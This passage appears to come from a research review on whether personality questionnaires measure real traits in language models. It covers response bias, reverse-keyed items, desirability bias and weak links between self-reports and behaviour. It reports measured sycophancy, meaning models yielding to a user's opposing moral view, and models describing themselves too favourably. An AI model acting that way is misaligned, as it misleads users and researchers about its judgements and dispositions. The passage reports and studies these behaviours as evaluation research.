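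The method of collecting answers may also contribute. Sühr and colleagues allowed the GPT models a single token per answer and recorded anything other than a valid option as 3. Petrov and colleagues found that accepting only replies that began with a digit produced an overwhelming proportion of 3s, so they let the models write up to 50 or 200 tokens and used the first digit that appeared. If many of the answers in Sühr and colleagues' study were invalid replies recorded as 3, they would have weakened any structure in the rest. This remains a guess, because the two groups tested different releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

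*Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) builds more detailed personas from interviews designed to bring out personality-related information, and reports more human-like variation between simulated people. If this added detail helps, some failures with demographic profiles come from too little information in the prompt and might disappear without a larger model.

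### What newer studies add

The models in most of these studies are now old. The newest ones Serapio-García and colleagues tested are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Of the instruction-tuned families they tested, only Flan-PaLM and Llama 2 have several published sizes.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) applies the convergent check to a different pair of tests, the BFI and a short form of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. The neuroticism scores from the two tests correlated at 0.91 in GPT-4o and 0.75 in GPT-3.5. Eysenck neuroticism also correlated more weakly with the other four BFI traits in GPT-4o, with an average strength of about 0.22 compared with 0.28 in GPT-3.5. But the models had written the personas from Eysenck profiles, and some descriptions closely resembled the questionnaire's items, so part of the agreement may come from personas that already contained the answers.

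*AI Psychometrics* (2025) found that responses from GPT-4 and Llama 3 had better validity than those from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, although all four models generally met its validity criteria. It used a questionnaire about accepting new technology, so its results are stronger evidence of a general improvement between model generations than of how models perform on personality tests.

Another approach is to build a questionnaire without assuming the Big Five traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about 12 kinds of behaviour that language models can display, gave them to 25 models and used factor analysis to group the items. Although the items were written specifically for language models, scores on the resulting questionnaire did not predict how the models behaved.

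## Do the scores reflect traits or a habit of answering?

A model that favours the upper end of the rating scale, whatever the items are about, gets repeatable scores and, on some questionnaires, a high alpha. Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models comes from habits like this. They gave 29 instruments to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open-weight and ten proprietary) and compared their answers with human data. Five of the instruments are the trait scales of the IPIP-NEO, with a human sample of 20,993. The other 24 measure attitudes to risk and include tasks such as choosing between lotteries, with a human sample of 1,507.

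The researchers treated each model as a single respondent, gave it no persona, and presented each item in a new chat. Their results therefore describe the models' default profiles, whereas the gains in validity with model size came from simulated profiles.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues represent the answer of model *i* to item *j* as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

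Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the model's trait level and ε is noise. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b* is positive if the model leans towards high answers and negative if towards low ones. It isn't multiplied by *k* because it doesn't depend on what the item states.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The expected averages for the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are then

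$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

The constant 2*m* does not affect how the two averages vary together across models, so their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = -\sigma_\theta^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta,b) - \mathrm{Cov}(b,\theta) + \sigma_b^2 = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The covariance between the forward and reverse averages is negative if models differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward averages have low reverse averages. It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both averages in the same direction.

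Subtracting one average from the other isolates a single model's trait, while adding them isolates its bias:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - m$$

Two invented models answering an extraversion questionnaire with a midpoint of 3 show why both kinds of item matter.

| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Score from forward items alone |
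|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Model B | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 + 2.4/2 = 4.2 | 6.0/2 − 3 = 0 | 4.2 |

Model A agrees that it is outgoing and agrees almost as strongly that it is reserved. Model B's answers are consistent. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both models a score of 4.2.

Sühr and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is twice this bias estimate. Their figure of about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 therefore corresponds to a bias of about 0.75 points, and their 0.6 for GPT-4 corresponds to 0.3 points.

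### How much of the difference between models is bias?

The correlations between forward and reverse averages had opposite signs in people and models. In people they ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism, and in models from 0.61 for agreeableness to 0.81 for extraversion. If trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, a correlation ρ gives the share of variance due to bias:

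$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

By this calculation, response bias explains 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among people.

These percentages measure how much of the difference between respondents comes from bias, not how much of any one answer does. They can be high because bias varies widely between models or because the trait hardly varies. With a bias variance of 0.4, for example, the share is 50 per cent if the trait variance is also 0.4, but 80 per cent if it is 0.1. Both seem to be true here, because the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint while their bias estimates are widely spread.

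Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Four of them have 8B parameters or fewer, but the fifth, TildeOpen, has 30B. Leaving out all five lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies bias shares of about 78 to 87 per cent. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the correlations either, since they changed by at most 0.08 when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without words such as "not".

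The direction of the bias also varies, with some models leaning towards high answers and others towards low ones. If training had simply made chatbots agreeable, we would expect them all to lean towards agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun (2025) found a lean towards "No" in English across 37,975 variations of classification questions. The benchmark's own tests found that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still strongly prefer one answer in yes/no tasks.

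Rewording a question without reversing it can miss this kind of bias. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), 16 models judged whether various actions were wise, and at least 15 leaned towards caution under five rewordings of that question. The researchers then asked whether each action was unwise or a mistake, using three reversed wordings. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B remained cautious, answering "Yes" to 75 to 90 per cent of the reversed questions, compared with 19 to 36 per cent of the originals. But three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B no longer leaned towards caution under any of the reversed wordings, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No". A small model's trait score could likewise stay stable across twenty rewordings because of a consistent habit of answering.

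In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that tests of sexism, racism and morality had acceptable reliability after minor rewording. Reliability fell significantly when they changed the order of the answer options, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were particularly inconsistent.

### Does the bias fade in larger models?

Among the 46 open-weight models, bias declined only slightly with model size. The correlations between absolute bias and log parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was significant. Even at −0.25, log parameter count would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in absolute bias. A steeper decline remains possible, and none of these models has more than 70B parameters.

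The ten proprietary models, all tested in April and May 2026, were three Anthropic Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, one Gemini model, two Qwen models and Grok 4.2. They were less biased than the open-weight models, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness (p = 0.007) and neuroticism (p = 0.028). Their median bias matched individual people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as high on openness and extraversion.

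Across 14 personality and risk instruments, Meyer and colleagues' index of bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. They prefer this comparison because averaging across people removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also cancels out differences between people who tend to answer high and people who tend to answer low, which makes the human figure a demanding standard.

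Ten proprietary models are too few to estimate how much of the variation among them is bias. If the correlation between their forward and reverse averages were zero, its 95 per cent interval would run from −0.63 to 0.63, which corresponds to a bias share of about 18 to 82 per cent. The variation could then come mostly from traits or mostly from bias. The observed correlations were positive, but weaker than those of the open-weight models.

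Familiarity with personality tests may explain part of the improvement. The bias index averaged 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality scales, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that training text contains more about personality tests than about risk instruments. Han and colleagues found that many capable models can match items to traits and produce a requested score. A model that has learned which way the items are keyed could answer them consistently but answer a less familiar test less consistently. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

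### Response orthogonality

Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions. It is 0 for a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and 0.5 for a fully balanced one. The idea also applies to behavioural tasks. If the risky lottery is always option B, a preference for the letter B looks like a taste for risk. Making the risky lottery option A in half of the problems separates the two.

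The effect on a trait score follows from the response model. Reversing the answers to the reverse-keyed items turns their average into θ − *b*. If these items are a proportion *p* of the scale, the score is

$$\text{score} = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

A bias of 1.0 adds 1 point to the Short Dark Triad's Machiavellianism score and 0.6 points to the BFI's openness score, but only 0.11 points to its agreeableness score, which has nearly equal numbers of forward-scored and reverse-scored items.

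Bias also affects how consistent the items appear. After reversal, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ²_θ + σ²_b, while two with opposite keying have one of σ²_θ − σ²_b. On a long scale, the average across all pairs is

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

If bias makes up 85 per cent of the variance between models and the trait makes up the other 15 per cent, both make a forward-only scale look consistent. On a balanced scale the bias cancels, so only the trait contributes. On a short balanced scale, slightly more than half of the pairs of items have opposite keying, so the average correlation between items can drop below zero and make alpha negative.

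This is close to what Meyer and colleagues found. Across the 29 instruments, those with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items tended to have a lower average correlation between items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task.

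The pattern held in all ten testing conditions, including those with earlier items in the prompt or reversed answer options. It was almost the same in models above and below 7.5B parameters. That split puts an 8B model in the larger group, so the comparison provides little evidence about models over 100B.

Meyer and colleagues count Serapio-García and colleagues' results among those that need re-evaluation. But the IPIP-NEO scales are nearly balanced, with 40 to 60 per cent of items reverse-keyed. At either end of that range, under the formula, only 4 per cent of the bias variance remains in the average covariance, so a bias shared by all items can hardly explain alphas above 0.90. The results more likely differ because Serapio-García and colleagues compared personas within one model, and changing the persona can shift the trait considerably.

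Researchers can also get the profile they want by choosing which items to include. Model A in the invented example scores 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items, 2.2 on the reverse-keyed ones after reversal, and 3.2 on a balanced set. The same answers could therefore make it look outgoing, reserved or average. Meyer and colleagues compared forward and reverse profiles on the 14 instruments with both kinds of item. The two profiles nearly coincided for the average person but differed much more for the models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. Someone who shortens a questionnaire to save computation could shift a model's profile in this way by accident.

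### How much do models differ at all?

If much of the difference between models is bias, their traits may differ little. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, or how well the items suit what they are meant to measure. The original items, written for people, were inadequate, but items adapted for language models could reach an adequate standard. They then gave the best questionnaire to all the models, and differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance.

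Their abstract describes this as 3 per cent of "total score variance", which could mean two things. If each answer counts as a score, the total includes differences between items, since almost any chatbot agrees more with a statement about being polite than with one about starting quarrels. If each trait average counts as a score, the total includes differences between traits within the same model, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Either way, 3 per cent is the share of variation that lies between models, not the reliability of a model's score. The 81 to 90 per cent that Meyer and colleagues report has a different denominator, because it is a share of only the differences between models.

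A 3 per cent share can still produce repeatable differences once researchers average many answers. Suppose the score is a single answer and the other 97 per cent is independent random noise. The reliability of an average of *k* answers is then

$$\frac{0.03k}{1 + 0.03(k-1)}$$

This is 0.03 for one answer, 0.65 for 60 and 0.90 for 300. Differences between items do not need to average out, because every model answers the same items. Small average differences are therefore compatible with the results of Shao and colleagues, whose classifier usually identified a model from its questionnaire answers. The classifier was less accurate at recognising the same model in another language, so part of what made each model recognisable depended on the language of the test.

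Averaging doesn't remove anything that affects every answer in the same way, so a repeatable difference may still be response bias. It also doesn't remove the effects of the chosen instrument. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured five models on 15 outcomes, using five instruments five times each. Preferences that stayed the same across instruments accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance, preferences that changed with the instrument for 18.6 per cent, and variation between repetitions for 31.1 per cent. Unlimited repetition would eliminate the variation between repetitions, but the stable preferences would still make up only about 13 per cent of the variance in a profile from one instrument (2.7/21.3).

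Models may still have stable individual patterns that Big Five scores capture poorly. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) compared how models rate words on 14 scales, including morality and emotional tone. After removing the ratings that models share and each model's directional bias, they found that stable reactions to particular words explained 4.8 to 34.0 per cent of the variance.

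Zierahn and colleagues found that scores on four of the Big Five traits also collapsed into one dimension, with correlations of at least 0.92. At that level, one trait's score accounts for about 85 per cent of the variance in another, so the four scores contain little more information than one.

A shared response bias could cause such an overlap on scales with mostly forward-keyed items, but so could a tendency to give desirable answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found evidence for the second explanation in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. One component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores. Models at one end of this component tended to agree with socially desirable items and reject statements about inner experience.

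GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34 on this component, at the far desirable end, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.52. In both pairs, the version sold as more capable was closer to the desirable end, though the developers have not published the models' sizes. This interpretation of the component is also partial, because human ratings of the items' desirability, inner-life content and four other properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the variance in how items related to it.

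### Weaker response bias, stronger desirability bias

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. A base model that barely responds to the items will score near the midpoint, so tuning may cause part of the shift simply by making the model respond to them, rather than by training in a particular manner.

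Larger or more capable models can show less response bias but more desirability bias because the two affect answers differently. Desirability moves the average answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, as a real trait would, so the decomposition by Meyer and colleagues includes it in the trait.

Suppose a larger model averages 4.6 on the forward items and 1.6 on the reverse items of an agreeableness scale, while a smaller one has Model A's averages of 4.2 and 3.8. The larger model has less bias (0.1 compared with 1.0) and a higher trait estimate (4.5 compared with 3.2). A questionnaire with only forward items would show a trait difference of 0.4 points instead of 1.3. The larger model's answers are more consistent, but they may consistently describe it too favorably.

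Trait estimates clustered near the midpoint in Meyer and colleagues' data, while PERSIST found desirable profiles. Part of the difference may arise because Meyer and colleagues presented items one at a time, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found GPT-4's answers least flattering. Many of the models Meyer and colleagues tested were also small, which may have contributed.

Less response bias doesn't necessarily make large models easier to tell apart. If they all show a similar desirable profile, the variation in their trait estimates may shrink along with the bias. For example, if bias variance fell from 0.40 to 0.10 while trait variance fell from 0.07 to 0.02, bias would still account for 83 per cent of their combined variance, down from 85.

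The keying of the questionnaire matters a great deal for a small model's results. An 8B model's score on a forward-only scale may mostly reflect its response bias. Since that bias can run in either direction, a less biased large model could score higher or lower. On a balanced scale, most of the bias cancels, and the most likely change in a larger model is towards a more desirable score, though GPT-5's extraversion score is an exception.

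Adding reverse-keyed items can remove much of the distortion from a small model's score, but it doesn't correct a consistently flattering profile. To correct that, researchers need something like the forced-choice test by Okada and colleagues.

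## Do the traits that models report predict behaviour better at larger sizes?

Even with both biases removed, a questionnaire score might not predict what a model does in other tasks. The criterion checks by Serapio-García and colleagues can't show whether it does, because they compared questionnaires only with other questionnaires. Researchers who measured behaviour separately have mostly found a weak link between scores and behaviour, or none. Some of their results suggest a stronger link in larger models, but they tested too few large models to establish a trend.

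### Comparing questionnaires with tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. They also measured the models' behaviour in five ways, using tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

| Measure | What the model does | One link expected from research on people |
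|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points on a bad one | Extraverts take more risks |
| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Open people stereotype less |
| Overconfidence | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence | Extraverts are more overconfident |
| Inconsistency | Rates its confidence in the same answers again | Conscientious people are more consistent |
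| Sycophancy | Judges a moral dilemma, then judges it again after a user takes the opposite view | Agreeable people conform more |

The researchers ran each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions) and three temperatures. For each model and measure, they fitted a regression that predicts the behaviour from the six trait scores. They then checked whether each coefficient had the sign that research on people suggests. They could check 28 of the 30 coefficients per model, because the research suggests no clear direction for the other two. If a model's answers had no link to its behaviour, about 50 per cent of the signs would match by chance.

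Counting signs ignores how strong a link is. With 27 independent observations, the measured correlation would have the right sign only about 69 per cent of the time if the true correlation were 0.1, and about 84 per cent if it were 0.2. A score in the sixties could therefore come from a weak but real link.

The regressions for single models are also narrow, because they only compare repeated runs of the same model. They test, for example, whether a model conforms more in the runs where it scores higher on agreeableness. But the questionnaire and the tasks used separate prompts, and the regressions already control for temperature and system prompt, so little else could link a run's score to its behaviour. A model that scored 4.5 on agreeableness and gave in to the user in every run would show no link, even though its score described its behaviour well. Larger models tend to answer more consistently,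 so this design may make a link harder to detect in them.

### Small and large models

Six of the 12 models have between 1.5B and 8B parameters. The other six, which the researchers call large, are Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B have a published size above 100B.

In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 43 to 50 per cent of the signs matched, compared with 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose 95 per cent interval excluded 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. The interval for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model of known size, included 50 per cent, so a high parameter count was not enough to produce a result clearly above chance. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-reports and behaviour do not align in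 small and mid-sized models, and align only modestly in some of the biggest.

Qwen3 235B's 82 per cent corresponds to 23 of 28 signs. If the signs were independent coin tosses, a result at least that high would occur about once in 2,200 attempts. The actual result is less surprising than that, because the same runs supply all six trait scores and so the signs aren't independent. Qwen3 is also newer than the smaller Qwen2.5 models, and its training may matter as much as its size.

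The researchers also fitted separate regressions for the small and large models. The signs of the coefficients match what research on people suggests in 14 of 28 cases for the small models (50 per cent) and 19 of 26 for the large ones (73 per cent), leaving out two coefficients that round to zero. The clearest change is in the link between agreeableness and sycophancy. Small models with higher agreeableness scores were less sycophantic (a coefficient of −10.46), while large models with higher scores were more sycophantic (6.61), as research on people suggests. Both results were statistically significant.

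Only about 24 per cent of the associations the researchers tested were significant, and 52 per cent of those had the expected sign. In the large group, four coefficients with a clear expected direction were significant. Three of them had the expected sign, and all three were for agreeableness.

A trend with size is therefore plausible but not established. The researchers report the two groups separately, with no test of the difference between them. The large group also contains both closed models, and six models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of developer and training.

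### The effect of assigning a persona

Personas should make a link between self-reports and behaviour easier to find, because they change the self-reports much more than repeated runs do. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues told the 12 models to play either an agreeable character or a disciplined, goal-oriented one, and phrased the instruction in three ways. They then used logistic regression to test whether they could tell which runs had the persona from the questionnaire scores or from the behaviour. A coefficient of β means a one-standard-deviation rise in a score multiplies the odds that the run had the persona by *e* to the power β.

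The agreeable persona had coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiply the odds by at least 36. Its coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiply the odds by 0.95 to 1.38, and were significant with only some phrasings. The disciplined persona had coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation. Its coefficients for risk-taking were only −0.14 to 0.20, and none of these were significant.

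The two sets of coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the regressions on self-reports used six scores at once and those on behaviour used one. But that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. These results pool all 12 models, so they don't show whether a persona changes behaviour more in the larger ones.

### A questionnaire written for language models

The Big Five come from research on people and may be the wrong traits for predicting what a language model does. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tested this with 300 items about observable behaviour, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models, from 17 developers, included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models when Contreras collected the data in March and April 2026. Each model answered every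 item 30 times.

A factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree items produced five scales: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (following the request without offering judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality combined with confidence) and verbosity (adding unrequested detail, disclaimers and offers). Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each scale.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected five replies from each model to each of 20 everyday requests, 2,500 replies in all. One request asks when the Roman Empire fell, which leaves the model free to add more than the date. In total, 151 people made 906 ratings of a sample of 300 replies, using one statement for each scale. Three language models also rated the replies, but none rated models from its own developer.

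This design compares models with each other, which is closer to what someone choosing between them needs. It tests, for example, whether the models that report the most caution also act the most cautiously.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
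| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, reported slightly below-average guardedness, but people rated its replies 1.92 standard deviations above average. Ratings by humans and by model judges correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models did differ in ways that a good questionnaire could have predicted. The sample includes frontier models of early 2026, so scale alone had not made self-reports good predictors of behaviour by then.

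### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Raters often disagreed about the same reply, and random disagreement lowers any correlation with their ratings. The correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without this noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here *r*ₓᵧ is the observed correlation, *r*ₓₓ the reliability of the self-reports and *r*ᵧᵧ the reliability of the human ratings. The denominator is the same upper limit that applies to the correlation between two imperfect personality tests. Contreras estimated *r*ᵧᵧ by splitting each model's ratings into random halves, correlating the halves across the 25 models, and adjusting the result because each half contains only half the ratings. Contreras estimated *r*ₓₓ by correlating the scores from the first 15 runs with those from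 the last 15.

For verbosity, the reliabilities were 0.994 and 0.31, which puts the ceiling at about 0.56 and the corrected correlation at 0.40/0.56, or 0.71. For guardedness, the reliabilities were 0.975 and 0.62, which puts the ceiling at about 0.78 and the corrected correlation at −0.14/0.78, or −0.18. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings of any scale, so noisy ratings can't explain its lack of a link.

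The correction increases both the estimate and its uncertainty. Before correction, the interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

The exception for verbosity also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano's self-reported verbosity was 3.72 standard deviations below average, and its human-rated verbosity was 1.77 below. The correlation calculated from the published standardised scores is 0.35 across all 25 models, slightly less than the reported 0.40. It falls to 0.11 without GPT-5.4 Nano.

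Other evidence on verbosity is mixed. When Contreras analysed the requests separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 requests and averaged 0.22 (p = 0.008). But self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, and at 0.35 with the number of times it offered further help. Response bias may also affect the scale's scores, because most of its items are forward-keyed.

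### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

The sample includes related models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that Contreras describes as differing in size. Contreras tested whether self-reports differ by size and found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Contreras did not analyse whether self-reports predict behaviour better in the larger models of a family.

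The published scores allow a rough check in three of the four families. The fourth, DeepSeek, can't isolate the effect of size because its pair is a general-purpose model and a reasoning model. The table gives the average distance between a model's self-report and its human rating across the five scales, in standard deviations. If the two were unrelated and normally distributed, the expected distance would be 1.13.

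| Developer | Top version | Middle version | Smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.29 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.82 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 1.62 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 0.77 (GPT-5.4) | 1.32 (GPT-5.4 Mini) | 1.01 (GPT-5.4 Nano) |
| Google | 1.29 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | | 1.69 (Gemini 3.1 Flash) |

In each product line, the top version has the smallest distance. If the order within each line were random, this would happen about one time in 18. But the distances for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are still larger than one would expect from unrelated scores, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B has a smaller distance (1.12) than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the human ratings also have standard errors above half a standard deviation. The pattern is too weak to show that size strengthens the link, but it is a reason to test more families.

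### Do the questionnaires and tasks target the same trait?

A weak link might also mean that the task doesn't measure the trait in the questionnaire. For example, an agreeable person can be kind to a user and still stick to a moral judgement when the user disagrees.

The card task has a different problem, because its prompt tells the model to maximise its points. If 31 cards are worth 10 points each and the other costs 100 points and ends the game, the expected total is highest at 21 or 22 cards. A model that can work this out should choose the same number under any persona. The problem may be worse for more capable models, since Mikaelson and colleagues attribute newer models' consistency on gambles to choosing the option with the higher expected value.

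The Big Five may predict behaviour better in other tasks. Contreras notes that when Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to shape models' personalities, the text the models wrote changed in the expected direction. This is evidence that assigned traits can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model's default scores predict it.

Matching the questions more closely to the tasks doesn't always improve prediction, however. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its behavioural scenarios from the questionnaire statements, and people checked that they matched. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly, and often failed to predict how models ranked against each other.

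The result was similar when Contreras kept only the four requests designed for each scale (average correlation 0.01). Human ratings of so few replies are less reliable, so this result is weaker evidence than the main one. Contreras also wrote 60 items that each describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Scores on these had almost no correlation with scores on the agree-or-disagree items for the same kinds of behaviour (−0.07 on average). Two self-report formats can therefore rank the same models differently.

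Relying on model judges can also make self-reports look better at predicting behaviour than they are. In Contreras's data, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was significant (p = 0.042), though not after correcting for the five scales tested. The correlation with model judges' ratings rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for reply length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these didn't explain it.

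Comparisons between small and large models also need to account for how much the self-reports vary. On the deference scale, all 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, which leaves little variation to predict behaviour from. If larger models give more uniformly desirable answers, their scores on other scales could also be close together. A correlation of 0.50 between self-reports and behaviour would fall to about 0.28 if the spread of self-reports halved, even if a given difference in score still corresponded to the same difference in behaviour.

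## Do methods for shaping a model's personality work the same way at every size?

Researchers can also try to change a model's personality, which they call shaping or steering. They can describe a personality in the prompt or alter the model's activations while it generates text. Prompts usually change questionnaire scores more in larger models. Steering through activations has worked in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but its strength doesn't change consistently with size.

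### Shaping by prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues wrote their prompts with 52 pairs of adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative". They started from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg and added words for aspects of the traits that it didn't cover. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set the intensity, which gave nine levels for each trait. For extraversion, the description includes "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent" at level 4, "extraverted" and "talkative" at level 7, and "extremely extraverted" and "extremely talkative" at level 9. The researchers combined the 45 settings (five traits at nine levels) with their 50 short self-descriptions and gave each model the IPIP-NEO under all 2,250 combinations.

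They measured success in two ways. The rank correlation shows only whether scores rise in the same order as the requested levels. The distance between the median scores at levels 1 and 9 shows how far the model's scores can move, up to 4 points.

The table averages the results over the five traits. The last column comes from a harder test that set all five traits at once.

| Model | Rank correlation | Distance, one trait set | Distance, all five set |
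|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

Flan-PaLM 8B followed the order of the levels almost perfectly, but its scores covered only half of the possible range, while those of Flan-PaLM 540B covered 92 per cent. Mistral 7B Instruct is a more extreme case. Its rank correlations were about 0.8, but its scores spanned an average of just 0.78 points. Reporting only the rank correlation would make some small models look as easy to shape as the largest ones.

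In the harder test, every prompt set each of the five traits to either extremely low or extremely high, which gives 32 combinations. A model might have to play someone extremely kind, extremely anxious and extremely disorganised at once. Flan-PaLM 8B kept 31 per cent of the distance it had moved when prompted on one trait at a time, compared with 79 per cent at 62B and 69 per cent at 540B. Larger Llama 2-Chat models moved further in both tests, but the share they kept stayed between 42 and 46 per cent from 7B to 70B.

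Some of the difficulty may come from the adjectives in the prompts. When the prompt set neuroticism to extremely low, Llama 2-Chat 13B still had a median neuroticism score of 3.79, well above the midpoint. Half of those prompts also set extraversion to extremely low, and one of the adjectives for low extraversion is "gloomy", which could raise neuroticism too. Extraversion was the easiest trait to set alongside the others, but the largest model in a family didn't always do best on it. In Flan-PaLM, the distance for extraversion was 1.06 at 8B, 3.44 at 62B and 2.91 at 540B.

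These questionnaire results partly reflect a model's ability to match words, since the prompt describes someone as talkative and the test then asks whether that person talks a lot. So Serapio-García and colleagues also had one leading model from each family write social media posts under the same 2,250 descriptions. Software trained on people's posts rated the personality in the text. The average rank correlation between the requested level and the rating was 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B, 0.78 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, 0.81 for Mixtral and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM 540B had the largest distance on the questionnaire but the lowest correlation in its writing, partly because of a low result for openness (0.47).

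The researchers didn't give this task to the smaller models, so we can't use it to compare sizes within a model family. Writing in character is also a limited kind of behaviour. When Han, Kocielnik and colleagues assigned personas to models, the personas hardly changed what the models did in risk and sycophancy tasks.

### Shaping through activations

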